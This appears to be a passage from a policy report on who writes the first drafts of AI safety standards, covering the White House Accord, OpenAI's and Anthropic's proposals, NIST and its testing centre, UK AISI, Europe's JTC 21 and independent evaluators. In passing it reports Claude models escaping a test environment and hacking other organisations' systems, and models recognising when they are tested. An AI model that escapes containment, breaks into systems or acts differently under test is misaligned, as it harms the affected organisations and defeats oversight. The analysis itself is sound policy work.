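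Expiry dates could also apply to the parts of a criterion that go out of date fastest. The median member's view of an acceptable failure rate may hold for years, while a reference model is out of date within one. Chinese models came to suspect tests more often within months, so even an annual expiry date might be too slow for the assumption that a model doesn't suspect it is being tested. A drafter could instead write a trigger, under which a test result stops counting as a pass once the model shows signs of suspecting a test in more than, say, a quarter of the transcripts. The committee would do well to label that threshold as a guess, since the next committee may copy it.

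## Companies as first drafters

The next guess a committee copies may well come from a company. American AI developers have drafted rules for their own industry at several levels, from a federal law to definitions of test methods. The most prominent example is a one-page agreement that President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026.

### The White House Accord

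The agreement is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the Trump administration's official name for AI. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, a report by Gold (2026) for the news site Semafor, traces the idea to a conversation that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had at a state dinner the week before. *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (Stan, 2026) gives the rest of the account, drawing on Semafor and Politico. Zuckerberg was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and circulated a draft before the executives had lunch with Trump. Huang helped gather support for it.

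Semafor relied on one unnamed source, and two more confirmed the story. Five people described Zuckerberg to Politico as the chief architect, and two of them said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text before the lunch. The two outlets may have spoken to some of the same people. Meta declined to comment to Politico. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Zuckerberg publicly credited the company leaders as a group. Both accounts could be true if he wrote the first version and others edited it.

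His draft doesn't appear to be public, so nobody outside the talks can say how much of it survived. The closest public record is the summary he gave reporters after the lunch, quoted in *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). He mentioned internal controls, ways of detecting problems, several layers of auditing, and reviews by company boards. All of these are in the signed text, but the document was already finished when he described it.

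The signatories were Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which later lists give as SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but their companies didn't sign. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes or paraphrases most of the text, which commits each company to four "layers":

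1. Controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and that stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work as intended and makes sure that problems get fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks whether the controls work as intended.
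4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and oversees the repairs.

This risk list is very short, and the phrase "areas like" leaves open what else it covers. It doesn't mention manipulation or automated AI research, and it covers loss of control only through the wording on alignment and hacking. There is no pass criterion, penalty or timetable.

Any of the executives could have refused to sign, which favoured whoever was most content with no agreement, so the drafter may not be to blame for this vagueness. Zuckerberg said he wanted an accord "that the whole industry could come to", but even this one did not include Microsoft and Amazon. Trump, the host, had promised that same day never to "stifle" the technology, so he was unlikely to sign anything strict.

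Amodei's signature is better evidence that the draft mattered. Anthropic had already published a proposal to let the government block dangerous models, but the accord includes no such power. Amodei signed anyway but stressed that it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the accord as a success in itself.

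### The argument over a regulator

Zuckerberg had already telephoned Trump in the week of 17 August, before the dinner, to raise concerns about a proposed national AI regulator, Politico reported. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) describes the two options the White House was considering by early September. One was a body like FINRA, which is funded by American stockbrokers and writes and enforces rules for them. The other was a voluntary ratings scheme like the Motion Picture Association's for films.

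An AI regulator modelled on either FINRA or the film rating system would have put companies in charge of the first draft. A film studio can release a film without a rating, but a broker can't simply ignore FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA's rules. If the White House had copied that oversight, an AI regulator modelled on FINRA could have given a public body the chance to reject what the industry wrote.

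Constantin argues that binding reviews proposed in Washington repeatedly become voluntary after contact with industry. In May, for instance, the White House was considering a working group that could oversee the testing of powerful models before release. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed this as an admission that large technology companies cannot regulate themselves (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*). The executive order that followed in June relied on voluntary review (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology).

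The accord came about six weeks after Zuckerberg's call and gave the White House something to announce without creating a regulator. Nothing on record shows that the accord is why no regulator was created. The pattern is suggestive, but an administration that disliked regulation might have ended up with voluntary rules regardless of who called.

### What an auditor would check

The accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the White House published those it had agreed on with the six companies. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

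| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Present a roadmap, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt "minimum internal standards" for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

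The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no date by which to finish.

Each company will apparently write its own minimum standards. The White House listed them among the things each company must do, called them "internal", and did not name a common text. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". Unless somebody supplies a shared standard, that will mean as the company intended, and the auditor will be checking the company against its own document.

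A company that expects to be audited against its own standard has a reason to promise less. Suppose two companies both watch for models that try to leave their test environment. The first company's standard has staff investigate every attempt within an hour, and the second's has them look at a random 1% of attempts each month. The auditor should report a failure if the first company's staff take two hours, but should report that everything is operating as intended at the second company if its staff look at their 1%.

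The order of the deadlines makes this worse. A company must choose its auditor a month before it must have the standards the auditor will use. An assertive auditor could use that month to ask for better standards, but the company is the client and can hire someone else.

Other texts might fill the gap. California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. An auditor could use that framework, though the company wrote it too. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop updated standards and best practices. A joint standard would stop each company from choosing its own level, but the six would still be drafting rules for themselves.

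The government could write a common text instead. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has a working group on the accord under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to *Trump's AI task force starts work* (Stan, 2026), the force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. The 120 days end on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the companies' standards are due. If officials want a common standard by then, six company documents will probably be the most convenient starting point.

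The accord also says that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did so, it would start from four steps that Zuckerberg reportedly drafted.

### OpenAI's plan for a federal law

A company can also draft the law it wants and offer it to legislators. On 2 June, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint that Khan's commentary annotates. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders the same week.

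Under the blueprint, developers would test for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, misalignment and progress towards AI that speeds up its own development. They would explain why any remaining risks are "appropriately managed", which leaves them to decide what counts as passing. An independent auditor would visit every year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, would evaluate the most capable models before release once it had the staff and expertise.

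CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. If it missed the legal deadline for an evaluation, the developer could release the model without penalty. For example, if CAISI had 30 days to evaluate each model and enough staff to evaluate three at once, and five developers submitted models in the same week, two of the models could be released without a finished evaluation. Khan objects that the rule would restrict developers least when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

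Khan's more fundamental concern is measurement. There is no accepted way to measure loss of control or progress towards self-improving AI, and whoever defines the benchmark "defines what counts as dangerous". OpenAI wants CAISI to write the methods in collaboration with developers, using measurements the developers supply. Khan thinks this would give companies more lasting influence than shaping the wording of the law would. Even if Congress passed an entirely neutral statute, companies would still have supplied most of its practical content.

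The blueprint's audits have the same weakness as the accord's. A company would write its own framework, write the report on how it applied the framework, and decide what to black out. The auditor would check compliance with the framework but not have to check whether the report was complete.

Khan calls the risk list "defensible" but also "convenient". The list concentrates on catastrophes and omits privacy, discrimination, fraud and job losses. Most existing AI regulation deals with these omitted harms, and preventing them costs a company money year after year. OpenAI would let states keep regulating areas such as child protection, but would have Congress override state laws on the catastrophic risks.

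That override could take effect at once, whereas Khan expects the test methods and a supply of qualified auditors to take years. If Congress passed everything together, California's law could lose its force before the federal system worked. Khan also warns that a complete draft, arriving when legislators feel rushed, "invites adoption of the ready-made version". Here again, the effort of writing an alternative favors the existing draft, this time for a national law.

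Still, the warning is a prediction about Congress, and legislators had other texts. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft bill at about the same time. Nor is a company draft always the laxest one available. The blueprint was stricter than government policy on one important point, because it would have made evaluation before release compulsory, while the June executive order kept it voluntary.

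### Ready-made definitions

The Frontier Model Forum is the main industry author of definitions and test methods, which attract less attention than meetings at the White House. Someone writing a standard has to say what an "uplift study" is. The Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* defines it as a trial that compares people who have the AI model with people who don't, like the trial in the invented cyberattack clause. In the Forum's biology example, the second group has only web search.

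Comparing a model with web search is a choice, even if it seems natural. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, based on interviews and workshops with experts at the Forum's member companies, advises evaluators to consider judging a system by the risk it adds beyond what web search already offers. It allows for absolute measures in some cases, such as harmful bias, but advises against making them the default everywhere. A drafter who copied this advice would adopt a position on what counts as passing, perhaps without noticing.

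Small differences between the Forum's documents could also matter. The taxonomy recommends testing a model's full capabilities against a specific type of attacker "rather than assuming an adversary of unlimited resources". Its example is someone who has stolen the model but lacks the computing power to retrain it. The best-practices brief recommends considering attackers ranging from amateurs to sophisticated, well-resourced groups. A committee that borrowed only from the taxonomy might let a developer leave hostile governments out of its tests.

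Clear cases of official documents copying the Forum's wording are hard to find, and in one traceable case the Forum borrowed from an official document. Its taxonomy takes its definition of red-teaming, or testing by simulated attack, from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The definition says this work often takes place "in collaboration with developers of AI". Trump revoked the order, but readers can still pick up its wording from the taxonomy.

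If an official text resembled a Forum brief, that alone would prove little, because both might draw on the same research. A convincing case would need a distinctive phrase or an unusual choice that appeared in the Forum's work first. Still, drafters can easily find the Forum's documents. Khan worries about benchmarks that industry writes, but advises Congress to take its disclosure rules from existing material, including company frameworks and transparency reports, California's law and the EU Code. The appendix to the commentary lists a Forum brief on the components of safety frameworks.

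### Why companies can write first

According to the taxonomy, developers generally test a model's maximum capabilities after it has learned to follow instructions but before they add safeguards. Outsiders can't examine that version unless the developer lets them, so a government drafter who wants to set a realistic threshold may have to ask the companies what their models can do.

AI companies also have the experts. Khan writes that a credible government evaluator would have to hire from the leading companies, because the expertise barely exists anywhere else, and would have to compete with their pay. Companies can also move quickly. Zuckerberg went from a dinner conversation to a signed accord in about a week, whereas an ISO committee draft has to stay open for comments for at least eight weeks.

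Of the advantages companies have as drafters, unpublished information is the hardest for outsiders to assess. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the lunch that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An OpenAI employee who knew of those warnings could have written a better clause on hacking than any official. But if the report is accurate, the company's executives would have had reasons not to want such a clause.

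The accord provides a small test of whether companies leave out what embarrasses them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts a series of incidents at three of the signatories that preceded the accord's clause on hacking. Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, after reaching the internet from a test environment. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. The drafters therefore included a danger that reflected badly on them, but it was already widely known, and leaving it out would have looked strange. A danger known only inside the companies would be a much better test, but outsiders could not tell whether the companies had omitted it.

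Another argument for company drafts is that developers are more likely to follow rules they wrote. This argument has some weight when the rules are voluntary, but less when a legislature can impose them anyway.

Neither the accord nor OpenAI's blueprint sets pass criteria, but California's legislators and the EU's independent chairs also left the thresholds to companies. The lack of agreed measurements probably explains this better than who drafted the rules. The drafter's interests are easier to see in the rules about consequences, such as making release the default when CAISI misses a deadline. A public drafter could just as easily have made delay the default.

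Companies that draft standards together could collude, a risk that doesn't arise when one company drafts alone. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for "legal certainty" so that developers can share test methods and best practices, which Khan reads as a request for protection from competition law. Sharing information about attacks has clear precedents. But competitors who meet to discuss thresholds could also agree on when to release models, or set requirements that a start-up can't afford.

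### Where companies disagree

Companies' drafts differ most on who can stop a release. Anthropic published its own framework eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. Anthropic (2026) would have developers test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators and answer to the government. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for the government to be able to "block or deter dangerous deployments". Khan compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

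| | White House Accord | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Voluntary pledge | Proposed law | Proposed law |
| Main concern | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, models that hack | Catastrophic risks, including loss of control and self-improving AI | Catastrophic risks |
| Outside check | An auditor the company hires | An auditor the company hires, plus CAISI | External evaluators, plus the government |
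| Can the government stop a release? | No provision | No | Yes |

Commercial positions may explain some of this. A company that already tests heavily loses less from compulsory testing than a rival that doesn't, and may even gain. Nvidia sells chips to other AI companies, so a slowdown would hurt it whichever of them was ahead. Companies that let anyone download their models would find it hard to report incidents, because they can't see what happens to a model afterwards. Khan notes that OpenAI's reporting rule would in effect exempt such models. Conviction may also matter. Amodei has called for slower development, while Zuckerberg has distanced Meta from such calls.

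Meta's record shows that a company's attitude to a standard can depend on who wrote it and what it demands. Meta refused to sign the EU Code, under which developers must set levels of risk and justify their decisions to a public office. A year later, its chief executive reportedly drafted an accord that requires neither.

These disagreements are useful to legislators. A legislator who read only OpenAI's blueprint could easily assume that a government evaluator should just give advice, but Anthropic's framework shows that this is a choice. Comparing the companies' drafts helps less with deciding which risks to list, because both companies start from catastrophic risks. An older Anthropic proposal for federal transparency rules, which also has each company write its own framework, names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms and misaligned models. A legislator could compare all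 three texts closely and not find a test for discrimination.

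## Public bodies, standards committees and independent evaluators as first drafters

A legislator who wanted such a test would have to find it outside the companies. Public agencies, standards committees and independent evaluators also write first drafts, though none has both the companies' inside knowledge and the power to make others comply. The most deliberate effort to do this is by NIST, the US standards agency, which writes full draft standards, called "zero drafts", and submits them to a standards body as proposals.

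### NIST's zero drafts

NIST launched the project as a pilot in March 2025. People involved in AI standards had kept telling the agency two things that are hard to reconcile. They needed standards quickly, but they also needed advice from many people who don't normally help to write them. NIST decided to consult those people before the formal process begins, in five steps:

1. NIST proposes topics and asks which should come first, how to limit them and what existing work to build on.
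2. It publishes a concept paper or outline for each topic it chooses.
3. After a round of comments, it writes an initial draft.
4. It revises the draft through further rounds of comments.
5. It submits the result to a standards body as a proposal for a new standard.

Like the drafter in the one-text procedure, NIST reads everyone's criticism and alone decides what to change. The parties in that procedure vote on the finished text, but most people who comment on a zero draft never do, because national delegations vote on it later in the standards body.

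NIST chose two of the four topics it offered: documentation for AI models and datasets, and testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). It set aside technical measures for synthetic content, such as watermarks, and shared terms for the parts of AI systems, but may return to both if the pilot continues.

### What the testing outline contains

NIST released the outline *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) in July 2025 and asked for comments by 12 September. Much of the outline defines four terms. The last column of the table applies NIST's definitions to the invented cyberattack clause.

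| Term | NIST's meaning, in short | In the cyberattack example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Judging whether, or how far, something meets set criteria by a documented method | The whole exercise |
| Verification | Checking that a system meets the specification its developer built it to | Checking the five-point limit, if the developer put it in the specification |
| Validation | Checking that a system meets the needs of a particular use | A hospital checking that a chatbot built on the model suits its patients |
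| Testing | Measuring something by a strict, repeatable procedure | The trial comparing the model with a search engine |

If a law later required developers to "test" for dangerous capabilities and a court used NIST's definition of the word, an open-ended search for unexpected behaviour might not count, because nobody can fully specify that procedure in advance.

None of this specifies a danger or a limit. Under the planned Clause 5, each organisation sets its own objectives, turns them into requirements and chooses methods to suit. NIST's examples of typical concerns are security, prevention of injuries, deliberate misuse, privacy, quality, and performance and efficiency. They don't include loss of control or discrimination. NIST also warns that some heavily debated aims, including some related to ethical behaviour, "may never be fully addressable" by these methods. A developer could quote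 that line as a reason not to measure discrimination.

NIST puts specific methods in an appendix, which it describes as necessarily incomplete. It argues that the field is changing too quickly for a standard to prescribe technical details. That worry is reasonable, since some of the pass criteria written in 2023 have aged badly. But without prescribed methods, two developers could both follow the standard and learn very different things. One might run the cyberattack trial with 200 people. The other might check that the model refuses 95% of a list of hacking requests, and would learn little about what the model could do for someone who rephrased them.

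Readers of the two reports might at least see the difference. NIST wants evaluators to document what they could and could not measure, how uncertain the results are, and why they chose one objective over another. This would put pressure on a developer with a weak test, but only if it published the report, which the outline doesn't require.

### What NIST keeps and gives up

NIST plans to send the finished draft to INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. If INCITS/AI agrees, it will propose the draft as a new project to SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI. After that, NIST does not expect to maintain the text and expects to have "no greater influence" than a typical contributor to a national body.

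So NIST gives up comment resolution and any say over revisions. It keeps only what later drafters leave unchanged, and some parts of a draft are much easier to change than others. A delegate can rewrite a definition in one comment, but widening the scope of a project SC 42 has already approved takes a two-thirds majority. If the approved scope covers only concepts and processes, a delegate who wants to add pass criteria will have to win that vote first.

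Dunietz, the head of NIST's AI standards group, adds in the slide deck *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that the agency will submit its drafts "at an advanced stage". A nearly finished text saves the working group time but leaves it fewer decisions to make. INCITS/AI could still rewrite the draft before proposing it, and SC 42 could turn it down. INCITS/AI's nominee for project leader may matter as much as NIST's wording, because a nominee from a large developer would take over the job of handling comments, which NIST had given up.

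The project was meant to save time, but by the end of July 2026, after nearly seventeen months, NIST had not submitted either draft. The testing draft, which bears more directly on safety evaluation, was still an outline. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), the first full version of the documentation draft, had just come out. It lists the fields that a public document about a model or dataset should or could contain. NIST took comments on it until 16 September and said the next revision might be the last.

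### Who comments on NIST's drafts

Anyone can send NIST a comment, and all comments go on the public record. Business groups were among those that commented. TechNet (2025), a trade association whose members include leading AI developers, submitted its comment on the last day of the comment period. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce praised the zero-draft process and called for standards that are voluntary and "industry-led". The Chamber had little reason to object, since an outline that lets each organisation set its own objectives would require very little of its members.

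Outside organisations can also work with NIST more closely by joining its AI Consortium. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, one of the consortium's six task groups deals with the testing draft. Individuals cannot join. An organisation has to pass NIST's screening, sign a research agreement and name every person who will take part. Members may describe the consortium in public only by using one approved paragraph, and must send NIST any planned op-ed for clearance.

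These conditions suit a company better than a campaign group. A company has lawyers to read the agreement and usually prefers to lobby quietly, while a campaign group's main tool is public criticism. The group could stay outside the consortium and email comments, but it would see the text later than the members. NIST could reply that contributors speak more freely when nobody can quote the discussion for publicity, and that the consortium is open to any organisation with something to contribute, including foreign ones.

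The consortium used to be called the AI Safety Institute Consortium. FedScoop, which covers US government technology, described its new name and scope as part of a "trend away from safety" under the Trump administration. The list of task groups only partly supports that reading, because NIST is also restarting a group on chemical and biological security.

### The American AI centre's own guidance

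NIST also houses the government's AI testing centre, which writes guidance and keeps control of it. The Biden administration created the centre as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI and then, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of its guidance is in the AI 800 series.

| Document | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
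| AI 800-1 | Managing the risk that people misuse a model | Second public draft, January 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Running automated benchmarks | First public draft, comments to 31 March 2026 |
| AI 800-3 | Statistics for benchmark results | Published |
| SP 2400-801 | Measuring uplift | First public draft, comments to 22 February 2027 |

Only the guidance on misuse, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (*Guidelines*, 2024), has had two public drafts to compare. When NIST announced the second draft in January 2025, it said it had added appendices on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological misuse, and had put more emphasis on marginal risk, meaning the danger that a model adds to what people can already do without it. The centre thus gave more detail on dangers that were already prominent and moved towards judging a model by comparison, which the developers' own association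 also recommends. The resemblance does not show that the association caused the change.

The benchmark guidance, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers how to make results valid and reproducible. Evaluators are expected to define their objectives and then choose benchmarks that fit, so they again decide which dangers to test for.

The method in the statistical report could decide whether a model passes. NIST recommends generalised linear mixed models, which can account for some questions being harder than others, and demonstrates them on the scores of 22 frontier models in three common benchmarks. In many cases, these mixed models measure the uncertainty in a score more precisely than the usual techniques. Suppose a standard requires the bottom of a model's margin of error to be at least 90%. A model that scores 91% on 1,000 questions has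 a margin of about 1.8 points by the usual formula, which puts the bottom at 89.2%, so it fails. If a better method reduced the margin to 0.9 points, the bottom would be 90.1% and the same answers would pass.

The newest text is the closest to the invented cyberattack clause. On 24 November 2026 the centre published a first draft on how to measure uplift, the extra help that a model gives. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces the draft, using "SI" for "super intelligence", the administration's term. The timing favours the companies, because comments close three weeks after the six signatories of the White House Accord are due to adopt their internal standards. By the time the centre revises its draft, the companies will already have written down how they measure uplift, if they measure it at all, and will have a reason to ask the centre to match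 their methods.

CAISSI also gets some of its tests from companies. In October 2026 Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, published a benchmark for dangerous chemistry through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The benchmark is meant to help government agencies judge the chemistry risks of AI models. Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so agencies may use the benchmark on models made by a part-owner of the company that wrote it. This doesn't show that the benchmark is flawed, but it is a good reason for somebody else to check the questions.

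NIST, too, has more than one position on testing. In August 2026 it released another first draft, described in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), on how evaluation can vary between uses. A committee that wants to start from an American government text will be able to choose among several.

### Britain's plan for best practice

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has chosen to agree on good practice with developers before turning to formal standards. In a speech at the United Nations on 22 September 2026, the prime minister promised work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. UK AISI published its plan on 12 October, saying that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". It wants to identify the practices developers most urgently need, work them out with industry and other technical bodies, including CAISSI, and use the results to inform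 technical standards.

In the plan, UK AISI observes that risks now emerge earlier, while a company is still developing a model. Taking this into account would change what most existing texts require. The invented clause, like many real ones, requires a test before release. It would not cover a model that broke into other organisations' systems from inside a test environment, as Anthropic's models did in the incidents before the Accord. A first draft that listed dangers by stage of development could cover such cases, but a later commenter would find it hard to add them to a standard built around the release date.

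UK AISI depends on the companies whose practices it wants to improve. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. But they point out that it has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill, and that its access has come under threat. This dependence gives it a reason to avoid writing a pass criterion that an important developer would fail. There is no sign that it has held back so far. For instance, it published its investigation of the attacks by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

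The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to go further. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British policy. The first is that nobody has defined the harms and the acceptable risks, which are in effect the risk list and the pass criterion. The next two are the lack of legal powers to access models and of independent checks on companies' safety claims. This order also makes sense for a drafter. A public body could set an acceptable level of risk without access to any model, but it would be guessing what current models can do.

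Government institutes have also begun to draft together. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a ten-member network that includes Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, and that completed its first joint guidance in July. The guidance, NAAIMES (2026), does not cover how to build an evaluation, how to test safeguards by attacking them, the special problems of testing AI agents, or how to interpret results. A pass criterion would be part of interpretation, and ten governments would have found it much harder to agree on that than on how to run a benchmark. They may have had to leave interpretation out to produce joint guidance at all.

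### Europe's committee

Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, drafts AI standards in Europe. Its texts can become harmonised standards and so gain more legal weight than anything NIST writes.

The members of JTC 21 are national standards bodies, which send delegations to its meetings and cast the votes. They also nominate experts to its working groups, where a project leader edits each draft and the group works through the comments. The European Commission has no vote, but it influences the text, first through its request for the standards and later by deciding whether to cite them.

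The Commission asked for the standards in 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025. The first to take legal effect, on quality management, did so almost eighteen months after that date. AI was a new subject for standards bodies, and the request ranged from data quality to cybersecurity, so a delay was likely no matter who wrote the drafts. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC allowed JTC 21 to skip the final vote on delayed standards. They also had a small group of experts already active in the committee finish the six most delayed drafts before the working groups considered them.

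This put a few people in the position of a single drafter. Under the new arrangement, an expert who dislikes a clause has to argue for changing a complete draft when everyone is short of time, whereas in a working group the expert can object while the group is still writing the clause. The standards bodies could fairly reply that the measure was temporary, that the drafters came from the committee itself, and that the working groups and national bodies could still respond to the draft. Companies also needed the standards before the law's duties applied to them, because otherwise each would have had to work out its own way to comply.

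Still, speed is harder on some participants than on others. Suppose following one standard takes a two-hour call and four hours of reading every week. Over two years that comes to about 600 hours, or a third of a full-time working year. A large company can pay for this out of its compliance budget, but a small charity may be unable to follow even one standard.

*Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, identified 143 of the committee's members. More than half came from companies or consultancies and about 9% from civil society. The count doesn't measure influence, since many members rarely speak. Companies also employ most of the people who know how to build and test these systems. But the count fits the evidence from American rulemaking, where industry dominated the contacts before an agency published anything.

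EU law tries to correct the imbalance by providing public funding for organisations that represent consumers, trade unions, environmental interests and small businesses in standards work. These organisations can attend and comment but cannot vote. The scheme predates the AI Act and has no place reserved for a human-rights or digital-rights group, although one of the Act's aims is to protect fundamental rights. A rights group that wants to influence a draft usually has to find its own funding or persuade one of the funded organisations to raise its point.

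### Independent evaluators

Independent evaluators seem well suited to drafting standards because they test models for a living and don't sell them. Non-profits such as METR have already shaped official texts. When the government institutes' joint guidance excluded problems specific to testing AI agents, NAAIMES referred readers to other documents, including an example protocol by METR and the benchmark guidance that NIST had issued as a draft. A body with no formal power can therefore write a method that governments recommend, as long as it publishes something usable before they need it.

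Evaluators learn most of what they know with the developers' permission. Anthropic, for example, had a veto over METR's October review, though it never used it. Even so, an evaluator who sees only what companies agree to show will tend to write criteria for the dangers visible in that material. An evaluator who embarrasses a developer also risks losing access, which matters more to an organisation whose whole expertise depends on it than to a government with other sources of information.

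Evaluators can also have a financial conflict of interest. METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. A commercial auditor is more vulnerable. With five clients of equal size, it could lose a fifth of its income by helping to draft a criterion that one of them fails. The auditors under the White House Accord will face the same pressure.

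The largest developers may set up their own evaluator. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), citing CNN, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. The discussions followed a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body similar to the one that regulates stockbrokers. If the companies funded the body jointly, no single company could dismiss an evaluator for a harsh result. But together they would still control its budget, and they would also control its standards unless a public agency approved its rules.

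Evaluators have a good chance of writing the first draft of test methods, because few others can explain from experience how long to let an agent run or how hard to try to draw out its abilities, and public bodies are short of such people. They have a fair chance with risk lists, since they can publish a template that others copy. Their chances are poor for pass criteria, because deciding how much extra help to an attacker is acceptable means deciding whose safety to trade for what benefit, and nobody has authorised a non-profit to do that. An evaluator could still write out two or three possible criteria and show which current models would pass each one, which would give a committee a better starting point than a single criterion.

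ISO's liaison rules are another obstacle, since a non-profit without the highest liaison status cannot propose a standard or lead a working group. An evaluator can contribute more easily through a national delegation, or through an agency like NIST that collects outside drafts and ideas.

### Who would write California's and Congress's standards

Under California's SB 53, large developers write their own frameworks and the state checks them afterwards. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead author, defends this division on the grounds that companies have much of the expertise, while the government doesn't yet have enough evidence to write good rules and shouldn't lock in bad ones. It argues that letting companies design their practices and disclose the evidence behind them should produce the evidence the government needs.

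The argument is strongest for the first year or two. After that, the early frameworks may be hard to replace for the same reason that other first drafts are. Singer and coauthors seem aware of this, because they expect California's early implementation choices to shape how it manages risks for years. One of these choices is how detailed a framework has to be. If the state accepts "we test for cyber risks and act when they are serious", the company can keep its pass criterion hidden. If the state requires the threshold, the comparison and the number of attempts, outsiders can compare companies and object to the laxest, even though the state still hasn't written a criterion itself.

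State officials have more control over incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services collects reports of serious incidents, so it can choose which questions to put on its form and which reports to follow up. If it asked whether a model had recognised that it was in a test, it could soon have better data on that problem than any developer has published. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so California's early decisions could spread beyond the state.

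A small group of people moves between different sides of this work. After finishing their work on the Carnegie report, one of its writers joined the Office of Emergency Services, another joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group joined OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, and they don't show that anyone slanted their advice. But an office may have trouble finding an expert with no ties to the companies.

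The US government might get to write more of the standards. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in who would decide what counts as dangerous.

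Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI was backing in September, sets no binding federal safety standards. The regulator would have to judge models case by case, probably starting from guidance or the companies' own frameworks. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so the regulator would need a pass criterion, even if it never published one. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. This would give public drafters the information they lack, but most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it at once, they would begin around June 2028, about 16 months after the companies' internal standards are due under the Accord.

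The Commerce Department also houses NIST and CAISI, so their drafts would be the obvious starting point for a new regulator. Companies want to influence those drafts too. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, called for common measurements and incident-reporting rules under American leadership.

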